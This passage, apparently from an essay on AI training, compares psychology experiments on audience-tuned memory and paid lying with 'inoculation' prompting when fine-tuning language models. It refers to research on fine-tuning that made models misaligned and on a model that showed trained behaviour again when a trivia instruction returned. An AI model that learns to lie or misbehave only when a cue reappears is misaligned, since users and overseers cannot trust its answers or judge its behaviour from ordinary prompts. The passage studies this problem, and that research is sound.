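People can also come to believe what they say to please someone. In a 1978 experiment, Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read about a man whose behaviour could be seen in different ways, for example as persistent or stubborn. Each student then described him to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to match the listener's opinion, and later remembered the original text as more favourable or unfavourable than it had been.

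Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues reported in 2008 that the reason for the slant matters. According to Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010), in *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory*, people who tailored their description only for a reward from the listener, or to be polite, did not have a biased memory of the text. This resembles the claim about well-paid liars, since people slanted what they said for an outside reason and still remembered accurately. But the experiments did not compare a large reward with a small one.

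Kopietz and colleagues had 156 students at Bielefeld University describe a man called Michael to a listener. They explicitly told half of the students to describe him favourably or unfavourably, in line with the listener's attitude. The other half learned the listener's attitude but were not told what to say. About ten minutes after sending their descriptions, the students wrote down what they remembered of the original text.

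The students without an instruction showed the memory bias, even if they learned the listener's attitude only after reading about Michael. In a pilot study with 37 students in that position, the attitude had a very large effect on their descriptions (d = 1.47) and later memory (d = 1.24). Obeying an explicit instruction did not bias memory in the same way.

This is the human result that looks most like inoculation. It differs from the 2024 replication, where students told to write an essay changed their opinions as much as those who could refuse. The students in the fee experiment already held an opinion on the subject, while Michael was a stranger whom participants had just read about and had no firm view of.

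However, the instruction may not have worked by excusing the slant. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, found that speakers' memories were biased after addressing a member of their own group but not after addressing an outsider. Nobody had ordered or paid them in either case. The difference depended on how far they trusted the listener. A speaker who trusts the listener's view may adopt it, whereas someone following an instruction has no particular reason to think the listener is right. Pinelli and colleagues (2022) note that people can show the bias without having produced a message, provided they feel that they share the listener's view.

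### What the person remembers

The students in these experiments could remember being told what to say. The well-paid student in 1959 could too, and he could use that memory in a situation nobody had prepared him for. If a friend asked him a month later whether the experiment was worth signing up for, he could reason that he had praised it for the money and that it was dull.

A model under a neutral prompt has nothing like this available. The prompt contains neither the instruction nor any record of the training examples and what accompanied them. The instruction could affect the model only during training, by influencing how its parameters changed. The student can discount his lie when someone asks him about it, but any discounting in the model must already have happened by the time it is prompted.

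A fine-tuned model may still carry some information about itself. *Conditional misalignment* mentions work by Laurène Vaugrante and colleagues in which models rated themselves as more harmful after training had made them misaligned, and as less harmful after further training had corrected the misalignment. But a model that can describe a tendency doesn't necessarily know that a request once accounted for it.

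Human experiments could more closely match the test on models if participants had time to forget. Researchers could pay students to lie, wait several months, and ask for their opinions again, reminding only half of them about the payment. If the well-paid students kept their original opinion only when reminded, they would have been relying on their memory of the payment. If they kept it either way, the payment would have protected their opinion at the time of the lie, as inoculation is supposed to protect a model during training.

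### Lying when told to

Perhaps people also learn conditional behaviour. The well-paid student might leave with the same opinion of the work but be more willing to lie for anyone who offers him twenty dollars. Experiments on induced compliance would almost always miss this, because they measure an opinion after the outside reason no longer applies and don't repeat the offer. Lepper's cheating game had the same limitation, since the children played it without a new threat.

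Slight evidence suggests that people's answers can depend on cues after they have argued for something. In a study by Schlenker and colleagues, students all made the same kind of speech against seat belts, but the beliefs they then reported depended on whether the supposed observers were interested in opinions or in morals. The students may only have been choosing the best excuse for the occasion, and nobody tested what they would do if asked for another speech.

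A direct test would bring paid liars back after a month and offer to pay half of them for a new lie. It would also need people who had never taken part, as the counterpart of the untrained model. The researchers would have to check whether the experienced liars also told lies that the new offer didn't cover, and did so only when they were paid. That would be the human version of what GPT-4.1 did when the instruction about trivia came back. Counting how many people accept the offer would reveal little, because nearly everyone offered twenty dollars in 1959 agreed the first time.
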